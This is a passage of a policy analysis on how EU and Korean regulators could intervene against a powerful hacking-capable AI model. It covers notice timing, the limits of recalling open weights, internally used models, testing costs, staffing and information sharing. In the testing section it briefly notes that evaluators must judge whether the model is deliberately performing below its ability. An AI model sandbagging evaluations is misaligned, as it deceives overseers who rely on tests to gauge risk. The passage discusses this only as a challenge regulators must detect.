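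The Commission has a better chance because it hears about a covered model earlier, almost seven months before release in the example. It can start asking questions at that point, and a company that plans to sell in the EU for years has good reason to answer. The Commission's legal power to forbid the release is less certain. Article 93 allows it to restrict a model's supply, which could be read to include a first sale, but the provider's main duties apply to models on the market. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure, although the Commission can shorten this in an emergency.

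Timing matters most for open-weight models. If the company sells access through its own servers, it can switch off the hacking model the day it receives an order. But once it has published the parameters, a recall can only remove them from the official download page, and neither regulator can retrieve the copies that thousands of people may already have.

Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to regulate. It is unclear whether the Korean Act covers them, and a recital of the EU Act excludes some models used purely for internal processes. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The AI Office could use that sentence to ask a company that already sells models in the EU about a powerful model it runs internally. But a recital cannot create a duty that is not in the articles, and a developer with no EU business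 could decline to answer.

### Who would do the testing

The hacking test involved ten attempts at each of 50 networks. If each attempt used $50 of computing, repeating the test once would cost $25,000, more than the largest Korean fine. The ministry would also need people who could build realistic networks, get past the safeguards and judge whether the model was performing below its ability.

Korea's best candidate is its AI Safety Institute. Park notes that the ministry assigned it to draft the safety guideline, so it knows what developers are supposed to do. But it is a research body with no power to demand access to a model. If a developer refused, the ministry would have to rely on its general power to require materials, and a court might not count a working model as material.

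The government budgets far less for this kind of work than for promoting AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth, gov’t barely dips toe* found that only 2 of the government's 533 AI projects in 2026 directly addressed AI's harms, with about 1.4 billion won between them out of a total of 9.9 trillion. This count gives little information about the institute's own budget. A ministry official said that next year's proposed budget includes a project on measures against AI's harms, and more such projects if those on safety and reliability are counted. Parliamentary oversight is also limited. By Park's count, 3 of the 20 members of the committee that supervises the ministry have a background in science or technology.

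The AI Office is better equipped but not large. According to the Commission, the office had more than 125 staff in 2025, who also write guidance, support research and promote AI in Europe. It can hire outside evaluators and call on a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. With these resources it can probably test one model thoroughly after a complaint, but it cannot repeat every developer's tests, so it will have to trust the Model Report for most models.

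Korea could benefit from the tests that the AI Office does run. Article 78 of the EU Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Under such an agreement, the ministry could read the AI Office's evaluation of the hacking model, which would cost much less than repeating the evaluation.
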